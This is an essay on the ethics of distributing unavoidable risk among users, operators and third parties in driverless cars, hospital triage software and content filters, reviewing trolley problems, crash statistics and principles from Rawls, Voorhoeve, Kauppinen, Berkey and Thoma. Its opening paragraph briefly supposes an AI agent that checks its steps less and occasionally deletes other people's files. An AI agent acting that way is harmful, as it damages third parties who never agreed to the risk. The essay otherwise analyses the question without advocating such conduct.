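# Who Should Bear the Risk When an AI System Cannot Avoid Harm

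## What unavoidable harm is and who can bear it

Unavoidable harm, in the ethics of AI systems, is harm that a system's choices can reduce or shift from one person to another but cannot eliminate. A driverless car that moves left in its lane to avoid a truck comes closer to anyone on its left. Hospital software that moves one patient up a queue moves other patients down. A stricter filter on a social network removes more threats but also more lawful posts. An AI agent, a model that carries out whole tasks on a computer by itself, can stop to check every step and waste its user's time, or check less and occasionally delete someone else's files. The people who design such systems decide who bears the remaining risk, whether or not they realize it.

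In engineering, risk is the expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-hundred chance of one death are therefore the same risk, 0.01 deaths. This definition is a convention that people can reasonably dispute. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, note that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, clearly prefers one certain death to two, but that it is less clear whether the same person must prefer a one-half chance of one death to a one-third chance of two. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67), but utilitarianism is compatible with other ways of weighing uncertain events.

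Unavoidable risk is risk that remains under every option open to the system. Chris Gerdes, who co-directs an automotive research centre at Stanford, has discussed a car that must either hit a cyclist who runs a red light or swerve into another car. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) replies that a protected bike lane would have kept the car and cyclist apart. So even if the car cannot avoid the risk at that moment, the city might have avoided it years before by building one, or the car might have avoided it five seconds earlier by going slower.

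### Who suffers, who pays and who gets the blame

The user is the person the system serves, such as a passenger or whoever gives an agent its instructions. The operator is the company or institution that deploys the system. A third party is anyone else the system affects, and a bystander is a third party who is physically present, such as a pedestrian at a crossing. The risk distribution is how much of the risk each party carries. A risk transfer is a change that lowers one party's risk and raises another's. It can also happen between two users, as when moving one patient up a queue makes another wait longer.

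Most lists of possible victims omit the operator because companies cannot be physically injured. They can still lose money and reputation, so "bearing" a harm can mean suffering it, paying for it or being blamed for it. A cyclist with a broken leg has suffered the harm even if an insurer pays the hospital and an inquiry blames nobody. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) make separate recommendations on culpability and compensation in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report by an expert group for the European Commission. On culpability, they want to prevent both impunity for avoidable harm and scapegoating. On compensation, they want clear rules of legal liability (the legal duty to pay for damage), and they allow for "no-fault" schemes that pay victims without first finding someone to blame.

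Compensation for an injury does not change who was in danger of it, but having to pay compensation affects the operator's incentives. A company that had to pay for injured passengers but not for injured cyclists would save money by shifting risk towards the cyclists.

### One emergency, or one policy repeated

Most people meet this subject through the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on the track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. In 2014 Jason Millar adapted it as the tunnel problem. A driverless car is approaching a narrow mountain tunnel when a child falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar asked both what the car should do and who should decide. When the Open Roboethics Initiative polled readers, 64% wanted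 the car to go straight and hit the child, and only 12% thought the manufacturer should decide.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defines a trolley case as one in which the car has exactly two possible actions, each with a known outcome. Each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither action satisfies all of them.

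Real driving almost never meets the second condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's sensors indicate an 80% probability that the shape ahead is a pedestrian, and that a pedestrian standing there has a 5% chance of stepping out too late for the car to stop. The chance of hitting someone is then 4%. The car could change lanes, but there is a 2% chance that it would hit a motorcyclist its sensors have missed. Changing lanes is the lower risk if the two collisions count as equally severe, but staying in the lane is the lower risk if the engineers rate the motorcycle crash as more than twice as bad. Nobody is certain to die either way, and who bears the risk depends on how severe the engineers estimate each collision to be.

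An engineer chose that estimate in advance, perhaps years before, with time to think, and so lacks the excuse of a human driver who swerves on instinct. The engineer also chose it for every car in the fleet. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and a severity estimate in that kind of software applies whenever the situation comes up.

The transportation researcher Noah Goodall made the case for risk management in 2016, and Bonnefon and colleagues took it up in their report for the Commission. On this view, designers should estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is, compare the options, and be able to defend the comparison. This approach always yields some action, whereas strict rules can conflict and leave a car with no instruction. Investigators can review the numbers after a crash, and engineers can correct them.

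It also has a weakness that its supporters admit. A sum treats a unit of risk as the same whoever bears it, so it can put danger on people who gain nothing from the trip and never agreed to it. A car that picks the least severe collision would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without.

### The statistical trolley

Even a situation that almost never ends badly will sometimes do so if it happens often enough. Krügel and Uhl call this a "statistical trolley", citing *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019). If a traffic situation occurs a million times, some collisions become unavoidable in the aggregate, and whoever sets the driving policy is choosing between groups of victims, much as the tram driver does in the trolley problem.

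Take an invented fleet whose engineers adopt a new lane position, further from oncoming traffic and nearer the kerb.

| Deaths per year (invented) | Old lane position | New lane position |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 12 | 8 |
| Cyclists | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 18 | 17 |

Total deaths fall by one a year, but cyclist deaths rise by half, from six to nine. Suppose the fleet passes cyclists 300 million times a year. The chance that any one pass kills the cyclist has risen from 1 in 50 million to about 1 in 33 million, a change no cyclist could notice. Yet if the passes are independent, the chance of a year with no cyclist deaths is now around 1 in 8,000. An investigator could not pick out the three extra victims, because each of the nine crashes would look like the kind that happened before.

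Whether the engineers should make the change depends on the principle one applies. If the aim is only to minimise deaths, they should, because the change would reduce the total. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow a car to give one group more protection only if no other group suffers more total harm than it does now, and the new lane position fails that test.

Although the example is invented, Krügel and Uhl describe a Google patent that covers the same manoeuvre. Under the patent, a car may move away from a large object such as a truck, for its own safety, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side. They also asked 1,807 people in Germany to place a driverless car between two other road users, telling them that the middle position made a collision least likely and that any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car from the middle towards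 the vehicle with fewer occupants, accepting a higher chance of some crash in return for a lower chance of the deadlier one. With one person on each side, they gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car passenger, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Krügel and Uhl have a reservation about the statistical trolley too, because it leaves out the trade-off between how often people crash and how badly. When a policy is presented as a list of certain deaths, it is easy to forget that a designer might accept more scraped doors to get fewer fatalities.

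Self-driving cars in real use still get into crashes that injure people. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, about 185 still happened, though Waymo's cars did not necessarily cause them. Understanding AI reported an earlier count of 34 crashes serious enough to set off an airbag over 96 million miles up to June 2025, or one every 2.8 million miles. Human drivers would have had an estimated 159. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common than with human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists were 78% less common, so risk was not shifted from one group to the other, but cyclists benefited less.

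### Where designers set the distribution

A driverless car divides risk largely through a cost function, a formula that scores the car's options so it can choose the one with the lowest score. If the formula heavily penalizes coming close to a cyclist, the car gives cyclists more room and leaves less for someone else. Hospital software divides risk by ranking patients, since their order in the queue determines who waits.

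A content filter or a medical alarm acts when a score exceeds a threshold. Wherever the threshold is set, the system will make two kinds of error. A false positive is acting on a case that did not call for it, such as removing a lawful post, which harms the person who wrote it. A false negative is failing to act on a case that did call for it, such as missing an emergency, which harms the patient who gets no help.

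Moving the filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Imagine 1,000 posts, of which 20 are real threats. At a high threshold, the filter removes 12 threats and 5 lawful posts. At a lower one, it removes 18 threats and 40 lawful posts, so six more people are spared a threat but 35 more lose a lawful post. A better model could reduce both kinds of error, but as long as it makes any, somebody has to decide who bears them.

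The division of risk is harder to find in AI agents, because no line of code sets how much an outsider's files are worth compared with the user's time. The division comes from the operator's written instructions and from training, in which developers reward some behaviours and discourage others, and perhaps nobody has written down the resulting balance.

### Are such dilemmas too rare to matter?

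Engineers have long been impatient with trolley problems. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) reports their complaint that a car that reaches such a dilemma has already failed, and that the work lies in preventing it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Keeling discusses, adds that a slow car will seldom face such a dilemma, while a fast one will seldom have enough control to choose between victims. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how little the car can know and how tyres grip the road.

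This seems mostly right about emergencies. Keeling offers a plausible exception, in which a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge and the car can brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. But the question of who should bear the risk doesn't depend on such cases being common, because a car distributes risk before any emergency, through its speed, its following distance and the room it leaves a cyclist. A rule to brake in a straight line doesn't determine any of these. Bonnefon and colleagues observe that it may be hard to say when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. They therefore judge the car's conduct over the whole sequence before the crash, including whether some reasonable earlier action would have prevented it.

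There is some evidence that an automated car's ordinary planning settings can shift sizeable amounts of risk between road users, even when there is no emergency. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) note that one manoeuvre can carry different risks for different people. For example, a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may be quite safe by its own measurements, while the other driver has hardly seen it coming. They simulated 683 traffic scenarios and compared a car that minimised only its own risk with one that also counted the risk to others. The second car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These are changes in a calculated score, from simulations in which other vehicles did not react to the car and the researchers set the uncertainty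 levels by hand, so they are not a forecast of injuries.

Trolley cases may still be useful, even if they never occur on the road. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist but helps predict how real gases behave. The comparison is a little generous, since physicists can check the gas law against real gases and nobody has an equivalent check for moral intuitions. Keeling's other argument is stronger. Expected harm is a sum over possible outcomes, and the sum is useless until someone has decided what counts in each outcome and how much. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A nearby car can brake, in which case the crowd dies, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid away from the crowd. If only the number of deaths mattered, the car would be obliged to kill him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to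 brake, and if he is right, a cost function that counts only deaths omits something that matters.

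## Principles for dividing a risk that cannot be removed

Keeling's motorcyclist example suggests that the number of deaths is not all that matters in a crash, and philosophers have made several proposals about what else does. The proposals conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a driverless car with one passenger must pass between a cyclist and an oncoming car on a narrow road, and has four ways to do it. The figures below give each person's chance of dying, in thousandths. Because death is the only harm counted, all the harms are equally severe. The figures are invented, and far higher than in ordinary driving.

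| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Other driver | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |

An engineer should choose A to minimize expected deaths, or B to protect whoever is in most danger, since nobody's risk under B is above 4 in 1,000. Only C gives all three people the same risk, and D places nearly all the risk on the passenger, who is the car's user. If the situation arose a thousand times, about eight people would die under A, six of them cyclists, and 13 or 14 under C.

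Engineers can build some of these preferences into a car's cost function. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) describes a path with a risk score of 10 for the passenger and 80 for a cyclist. The path's total rating is 90 if the car adds the scores, 80 if it uses only the highest score, and 10 if it uses only the passenger's score. In normal traffic, a car using any of these rules would drive safely. Leben predicts that over millions of trips, the car that adds the scores would have fewer collisions, while the car that uses the highest score might have fewer fatal ones. This is a guess, and he proposes testing it with a simulation.

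### Minimising the total

The usual argument for A is that every life counts equally, so two deaths are twice as bad as one. There is also an argument from self-interest, because people switch roles and someone who drives today may cycle tomorrow. If everyone spent a third of their time in each role, each person's risk would be about 2.7 under A, 3.3 under B or D, and 4.5 under C. Risk would then be equal under every option and lowest under A, so even an egalitarian could choose A. Berkey argues similarly in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that a rule of minimising total harm tends to equalise people's risks in advance, because nobody can usually predict who will be where when a crash happens.

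Some people don't switch roles, though. Berkey's example is someone who always travels a particular road in the same direction. A more common example would be someone who cycles everywhere and never gets into a car. Under A, that person would face six times the risk that a full-time passenger would. The cyclist can complain that everyone else's safety always comes at the expense of the same people, and adding up deaths doesn't account for that complaint.

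Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, take such complaints very seriously. In their view, a liberal democracy may not violate one person's fundamental rights to benefit others, however large the benefit. They discuss the philosopher Patrick Lin's worry that a technology might halve America's 32,000 annual road deaths by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived.

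Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that a decision should be judged by each person's risk when society makes it. A glued-in windscreen may delay the rescue of someone who then bleeds to death, but fitting it was in that person's interest because it improved their chances of survival. By the same reasoning, the 4,000 have no complaint if driverless cars had lowered their risk too. The reply fails if the cars raise the risk to an identifiable group, as the invented fleet's new lane position did for cyclists.

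### Counting only comparable harms

Adding up harms also allows many small ones to outweigh a grave one. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or run an equal risk of starting a rock slide that would crush a thousand parked cars without hurting anyone. With enough cars, minimising the sum would mean risking the cyclist's arm. Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rock slide instead.

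He borrows the principle behind this from Alex Voorhoeve, whose "relevance view" limits which harms may be added up. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) asks which programme a health manager should fund when there is money for only one. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and the manager should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can therefore take priority over saving one young adult from fatal appendicitis, but preventing any number of mild headaches cannot.

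Voorhoeve counts a claim as relevant if the person who holds it could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim, when that claim belongs to a stranger. On this view, people may spend their own money to prevent their own paraplegia even if it could have saved a stranger's life, but they may not do so to prevent a headache. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 63.9% gave answers that fit this view: enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a life, but no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% would save the life in both cases, and only 4.1% would let enough of either harm outweigh it. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably over-represents people with an interest in the question.

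The relevance view has trouble with small risks, which are most of the risks in traffic. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, points out that it seems fine to cure someone's headache by a method that carries a tiny risk of killing them. But if we do this often enough, somebody will probably die so that many people can be cured of headaches, which is a trade the relevance view forbids. Driving speed raises the same problem. A slightly faster car saves each passenger a minute and adds a tiny risk for somebody, and a large enough fleet will kill someone to save people time. This is worse than the headache case, because the person who dies may not be one of those who saved time. An engineer who applies the relevance view to each trip will see no harm in the extra speed, but applying it to the whole fleet would rule out all but very low speeds.

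Philosophers have not settled this. Joe Horton has made a similar objection. Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the conflict would arise even without risk, and blames some assumptions about how a person's choices at different times must fit together. Patrick Tomlin has argued that the view is internally inconsistent, and Mann defends the view in *The relevance view*. Voorhoeve considers only natural harms and outcomes that are certain, so anyone who uses his view to program a car extends it to a case he set aside.

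### Protecting whoever is in most danger

The best-known argument for something like B comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. He thought they would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible, a rule philosophers call maximin.

Leben turned maximin into a collision algorithm in 2017, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example. A car can slow down and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 0.05 chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger with a 0.01 chance. Anyone it spares has a 0.99 chance. The algorithm finds the lowest survival chance under each action and picks the action where that chance is higher, so the car slows down and hits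 the pedestrians. If the lowest chances tie, the algorithm compares the next-lowest, and so on, and chooses at random if they never differ.

Slowing down causes about 3.8 expected deaths here, and swerving causes about 1.0. If the two survival chances were reversed, the car would swerve, even though there would still be four people on one side and one on the other.

Leben replies that any moral rule will sometimes give a strange result if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who did not know which of the five they would be might prefer maximin. The second reply is doubtful. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five has a 24% chance of surviving if the car slows down and a 79% chance if it swerves, so they would surely want it to swerve. Rawls could answer that people behind his veil don't know the odds of being anyone in particular. Leben can't easily give this answer,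 because he justifies comparing the next-lowest chances by supposing that people have an equal chance of being each player.

Keeling also rejects Leben's algorithm, using the Archimedean property, an axiom of standard decision theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a terrible one, must be willing to accept some small enough chance of the terrible outcome to get the good one instead of the middling one. Most people accept such chances whenever they cross a road to buy coffee. Maximin rules them out, however small they are. In the four-option case, it would rank risks of 5.8, 5.9 and 5.8 above option A, more than doubling the total risk to reduce the cyclist's by one in ten thousand.

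Keeling also doubts that Rawls's rule applies to probabilities. Rawls meant it for "primary goods", the things people want whatever their plans in life. Survival may be a primary good, but a probability of survival is not obviously one. Whether the rule compares survival or its probability affects who dies. If everyone the car hit were certain to die, the worst-off person would die either way, and the rule would then compare outcomes for the next-worst-off person, who survives only if the car swerves. In Leben's example, the rule has the car hit the pedestrians because they have a slight chance of surviving.

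The algorithm also gives the most protection to the person least likely to survive a crash, so a cyclist might in theory be safer from such cars without a helmet. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that the incentive to ride without one is weak, because these dilemmas are rare and a helmet helps in every other kind of crash.

### Equal shares and lotteries

All three people are in more danger under option C than under option B. The attraction of C is that they share the risk equally, so choosing it means endangering everyone for the sake of equality. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Berkey avoids it by giving priority to reducing total harm whenever that conflicts with equality. Equality then becomes something like a tie-breaker, which is a much weaker principle than the one that leads to C.

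A lottery gives people equal chances instead of equal outcomes. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either one stranger or five might toss a coin, to give each person the same chance. On average three people would then die, compared with one if the rescuer always saved the five. A lottery weighted by numbers, in which the five are saved five times out of six, lowers the average to 1.7. Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, proposes something similar for driverless cars, objecting that automatically killing one person to spare five ignores that person's interests. Scharding wants to divide the risk among everyone exposed to it, so that a car will probably, but not always, kill the smaller number of people.

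A lottery can work well in the four-option case. Suppose the car chooses D 37% of the time and A 63% of the time. Before the draw, the passenger and the cyclist each face a risk of just under 4, and the other driver faces 0.8. All three face less risk than under C. The highest risk is slightly lower than under B, and the total is 8.7 instead of 10.

A lottery only helps if we measure risk before the draw. Afterwards, someone still faces a risk of 6 or 9, just as they would have without it, and the family of a dead passenger will learn that the car rejected a much safer option for her because of a random number. People who accept lotteries for jury service may well not accept that. Traffic also already assigns risk by chance to anyone who drives, walks and cycles, so for them an artificial draw adds deaths without adding much fairness. It makes more sense for someone who only cycles.

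### What the exposed person gets in return

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to weighing one person's risks against another's benefits. He holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. However large the total benefit, overriding the right requires that the person at risk belong to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their own advantage. Ordinary driving can meet this condition among drivers, who endanger each other but all get to drive in return.

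The full-time cyclist doesn't get that return. Under A, she carries three-quarters of the risk of someone else's trip. She might still benefit from the fleet if it injures cyclists less often than human drivers did. But Hansson requires the exchange to be fair as well as advantageous, and she could reasonably ask why passengers gain so much more. A compensation fund could be part of the exchange, but it could not compensate a cyclist who is killed.

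Hansson's condition seems to describe well what is wrong with A, but it is hard to program because it applies to a whole system of risks and benefits. It can rule out a fleet's policy without determining which of four lane positions a car should take. It also gives anyone who benefits little from modern transport, such as a hermit who walks to the village once a month, a valid objection to every car on the road.

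### Who created the danger

Most of these principles give the same answer whether a pedestrian was careless or careful. Kauppinen thinks carelessness can change the answer. In a case he calls Reckless, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of Ricky's truck. She can't stop, and can only avoid them by steering onto a footpath where Sven is walking. Kauppinen believes Ricky would be wrong to steer at Sven, who did nothing to bring the situation about, even though one person would die instead of three.

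Kauppinen calls the students liable to harm, meaning that a choice they are responsible for has taken away their right not to be harmed in this way. He doesn't think they deserve to die. He takes the idea of liability from Jeff McMahan and other philosophers of self-defence, who use it to explain why someone may kill three robbers to save one innocent victim. Unlike the robbers, the students threaten nobody and only force Ricky to choose. Kauppinen accepts this difference but thinks the same idea of fairness still applies, because Sven would otherwise suffer for somebody else's fun.

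Lost Runners is physically almost the same case. Three men in the Stockholm marathon follow a misleading sign, take a wrong turn and jump over a barrier in front of Billy's car, believing with good reason that the road is closed to traffic. Billy can hit either them or Ned, a lone pedestrian. The runners caused the danger as much as the students did, but they could not have known they were causing it, so they have lost no rights and Billy should steer towards Ned.

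Kauppinen derives three conditions from such cases. People are responsible for a risky situation if they acted voluntarily, could have known that their action carried a more than negligible risk of creating it, and had a reasonable alternative. The lost runners fail the knowledge condition. If the students had been fleeing a terrorist attack, they would have had no reasonable alternative. When someone meets all three conditions, a driver who can shift the risk onto them should normally do so. This is a presumption, so a parent might be allowed to spare their own child, and preventing a catastrophe might justify harming an innocent person.

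He supports this with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a theory on which an act is permissible roughly when it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The students could easily have avoided the risk, so they have a weaker objection to a rule that puts it on them than Sven has to one that puts it on him. That seems right, but it doesn't show how many students' lives would outweigh Sven's. A rule that let thirty careless teenagers die to spare him would be harsh, and Kauppinen doesn't discuss where between three and thirty the presumption might no longer hold.

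### The careful passenger

Kauppinen's main conclusion is about people who have not been careless. In his case Conscientious User, Jerry keeps his self-driving car well maintained and up to date, but freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside, and either option has a high risk of killing someone. Kauppinen argues that the car should crash into the ravine. He relies on his rule that whoever can shift an unavoidable risk onto a liable person should normally do so, and he needs four further assumptions to apply the rule to Jerry.

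Kauppinen starts by assuming that Jerry is slightly responsible, because he chose to ride in a car and should know that cars sometimes endanger people. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin seem to disagree. They write that a user whose car crashes did nothing different from any other user and was "simply unlucky". Kauppinen answers that bad luck may clear Jerry of blame, but that he never said Jerry was to blame. His point is that Jerry took a gamble and lost, while Janey took no gamble.

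The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree that using a car imposes risks on others and that users should bear the burden. They object to placing all of it on the user whose car happens to crash, and would prefer a tax or compulsory insurance that spreads the cost over all users. A policy of protecting outsiders also spreads the risk before any crash happens, because every user takes on the same tiny chance of ending up in the ravine. After the crash, the harm falls entirely on Jerry, because insurance cannot spread a death among users.

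Kauppinen also assumes that even slight responsibility makes a person liable to some harm. McMahan defends a strong version of this view, on which a pedestrian may kill a careful driver whose car has gone out of control. Many people will find that hard to accept. Kauppinen does not fully accept it either, and holds that the careful driver's liability is so low that the pedestrian should share the burden if possible. If she could save herself by injuring the driver so that he lost a leg instead of his life, she should do it, even if she would lose one of her own fingers.

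Kauppinen also assumes that Janey is not liable, even though she could have stayed at home. This is reasonable because lying in a park creates negligible danger, unlike moving a heavy machine past unprotected people. The reasoning works well for sunbathers but is less clear for the cyclist in the four-option case, since anyone who rides in traffic knows that a car may have to swerve around them. The best answer is probably that a bicycle adds very little danger for other people. The other driver, however, also chose to drive, so if choosing a car makes the passenger liable, it makes him liable as well. Kauppinen's argument therefore supports moving risk from the cyclist to the passenger, but it does not support putting 9 on the passenger and 0.5 on the other driver, as option D does.

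Kauppinen's last assumption is that whoever programs the car is a neutral third party, which makes Jerry's case different from a human driver's. He describes a careful driver, Sherry, whose car careers towards a sunbather in the same way. He leaves open whether she must steer herself into a ravine, because most moral theories other than consequentialism let people give some priority to their own lives. A programmer, who is not in the car, has no such excuse. For the same reason, Kauppinen would not let Jerry choose a setting that guarantees his own survival. It may be too much to ask Sherry to accept near-certain death, but it is reasonable to ask Jerry to accept a minute chance of dying when he buys the car. A manufacturer might reply that it isn't neutral, because Jerry is its customer.

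If the rule and all four assumptions hold, the car should by default direct the larger share of the risk towards its user. Sharing a risk is difficult when only one person can be hit, so Kauppinen suggests a weighted lottery. Because Jerry's liability is slight, the car might, for example, endanger him with a probability of 4/5 and Janey with a probability of 1/5. Kauppinen doesn't derive these numbers, but they show how software could respond to a small difference in responsibility that a human driver would have to treat as all or nothing.

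### Passengers without a choice, and cars that cannot tell

The argument fails for passengers who had no reasonable alternative. Kauppinen accepts that a driver is fully excused if nobody else can get a heart attack patient to hospital in time. The same reasoning should excuse a blind woman who lives far from any bus route and needs a driverless car to get to work. A child in the back seat made no choice. By Kauppinen's own conditions, these passengers are as innocent as Janey, and a car that always favours the sunbather treats them unjustly.

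A car could make exceptions only if it had information about why its passengers were travelling, and Kauppinen doubts that machines can make such judgments. To distinguish Reckless from Lost Runners, a car would have to work out, just before a crash, what the running men believed about the road. He thinks people do this tolerably well, as when we resent a subway passenger who pushes us through inattention but not one who loses his balance. AI has improved enormously since he wrote, when automated cars still misread traffic lights, but even a car with excellent vision can't detect a misleading sign three streets away, and Billy recognised the runners only because he knew about the marathon.

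Kauppinen presents placing the risk on the user by default as a special case that doesn't require knowing the user's state of mind. That is true for an adult with other ways to travel, but not for the blind commuter.

He considers two ways of living with the machines' limitations. Society could accept some injustice in exchange for fewer deaths, or it could require human drivers to take over wherever pedestrians are common. The second option looks much worse now than when he proposed it, because Waymo's cars injure pedestrians much less often than human drivers do. Requiring human drivers so that they can occasionally tell a reckless runner from a lost one would injure far more innocent people than it protected.

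### Automated cars and ordinary cars

The passenger may be able to afford a driverless car when the other driver cannot, even though the two don't differ in their responsibility for driving. Berkey's chapter is about the years when automated and ordinary cars share the road. He proposes that carmakers distribute risk as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason to do otherwise. Reducing total harm is one such reason. Another is that walkers and cyclists impose little or no risk on others, so vehicle occupants should bear more risk than walkers and cyclists do. He wants risk to be equal between the occupants of different vehicles.

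In the Cliffside Road case, a bus carrying 31 people has swerved into the lane of an automated car. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing everyone on the bus, or about 28 expected deaths. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying. A car that always protected its occupant would stay in its lane.

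In a second case, Country Road, a small car has stopped across the road in front of an automated SUV. Swerving through the opposite lane is safest for the SUV's occupant, but there is a 70% chance that a truck will then swerve and hit the stopped car, probably killing both people inside. The SUV could instead steer into a concrete wall, with a 2% chance of death for its occupant and a 30% chance of serious injury. If the SUV takes the opposite lane, it may not touch anything, and a crash between the truck and the car will look like one between two human drivers.

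Minimising total harm would already rule out the selfish choice in both cases. Berkey adds that the selfish choice would be unfair even if the totals were equal, because the first people to own automated cars will probably be rich. He imagines that income decides who rides in automated cars and who rides in ordinary ones, and that crashes between the two kill the occupants of ordinary cars five times as often, mainly because of how the automated cars are programmed. Richer people would then be buying safety at the expense of those who couldn't afford it. Large SUVs already have a similar effect, and Berkey thinks this should trouble people more than it does.

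Berkey holds that every company has a duty not to be the first to sell an automated car that systematically favours its occupants. He concedes that such selfish cars, which might make everyone safer than they are today, would be better than no automated cars. But he thinks companies have another option, because a fairly programmed car would still be much safer for its occupants than an ordinary one, and companies could explain this to buyers. Once one company has sold a selfish car, it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because holding back would no longer change how the risk is distributed. This makes the duty fragile, and Berkey would prefer a law.

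His conclusion depends on who has access to automated cars. If they cost no more than ordinary ones, he thinks their users would be entitled to some priority, because people who still chose to drive would be imposing an avoidable risk. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, go further and argue that under certain conditions driving an ordinary car will become like driving drunk. This fits Kauppinen's requirement of a reasonable alternative. A commuter who can't afford a driverless car is no more liable than a passenger in one, but someone who drives for pleasure may be. Robotaxis could make that alternative widely available sooner, because people can use one without buying it.

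Taken together, Kauppinen and Berkey favour equal risk for the passenger and the other driver, and less for the cyclist. None of the four options divides the risk this way. A risk of 4 each for the passenger and the other driver, and 1 for the cyclist, would come close. The total would be 9, slightly more than under A.

### Patients

The argument from responsibility applies much less to a hospital queue. Jerry set a heavy machine moving near other people, but a patient with appendicitis has done nothing to endanger the next patient, and neither of them caused the shortage of surgeons that makes one of them wait. Hospital software also can't put the risk on the user instead of an outsider, because both patients are users. They are in a similar position to Ned and the lost runners, where Kauppinen resorts to minimising the sum of relevant harms. Voorhoeve developed the relevance view for this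 kind of case, in which the threats are natural and nobody is responsible for them.

There are exceptions. Suppose a drunk driver and the pedestrian he hit arrive at a hospital together, equally badly hurt, and only one operating theatre is free. The driver could have known the danger and taken a taxi, and nobody forced him to drink, so on Kauppinen's account the pedestrian should go first. The case for giving smokers lower priority is much weaker, because addiction makes it doubtful that they act voluntarily, and they most obviously endanger themselves. A hospital that ranked patients by responsibility would also have to establish the facts before treating anyone, sometimes while the patient was unconscious.

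With responsibility mostly set aside, the remaining principles differ over what makes a patient's claim strong. Maximin favours the patient who would otherwise be worst off, even if treatment would barely help. Voorhoeve counts both how badly off patients are and how much they would gain, so a moderately ill patient who would recover fully can have a stronger claim than a dying one who would gain a week. Leben's algorithm could include quality-adjusted life years, which measure how long and how well someone will live. A car would need health data on everyone around it to use them. A hospital already has the records, but the measure would usually rank a 75-year-old below a 25-year-old with the same illness and chance of a cure. A lottery between patients with equal claims is easier to defend than one on the road, because it causes no extra deaths. Treating people in order of arrival is often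 a substitute for a lottery, though it favours those who live near the hospital.

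## Whether a system should act for its user or for everyone

When a driverless car swerves, the decision might belong to its passenger, to the engineer who wrote the software or to the regulator who approved it. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this uncertainty the moral proxy problem. A system that can't be responsible for its own choices acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for some human being, and it is often unclear which one. It could stand in for its user, who faces one dangerous situation at a time, or for a designer or regulator, whose decision applies to every copy of the system.

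Thoma argues that when outcomes are uncertain, what the car should do can depend on whether it acts for the passenger or the regulator, because someone who decides once may reasonably be more cautious than someone who decides for a whole fleet.

### One lane change, or 100,000

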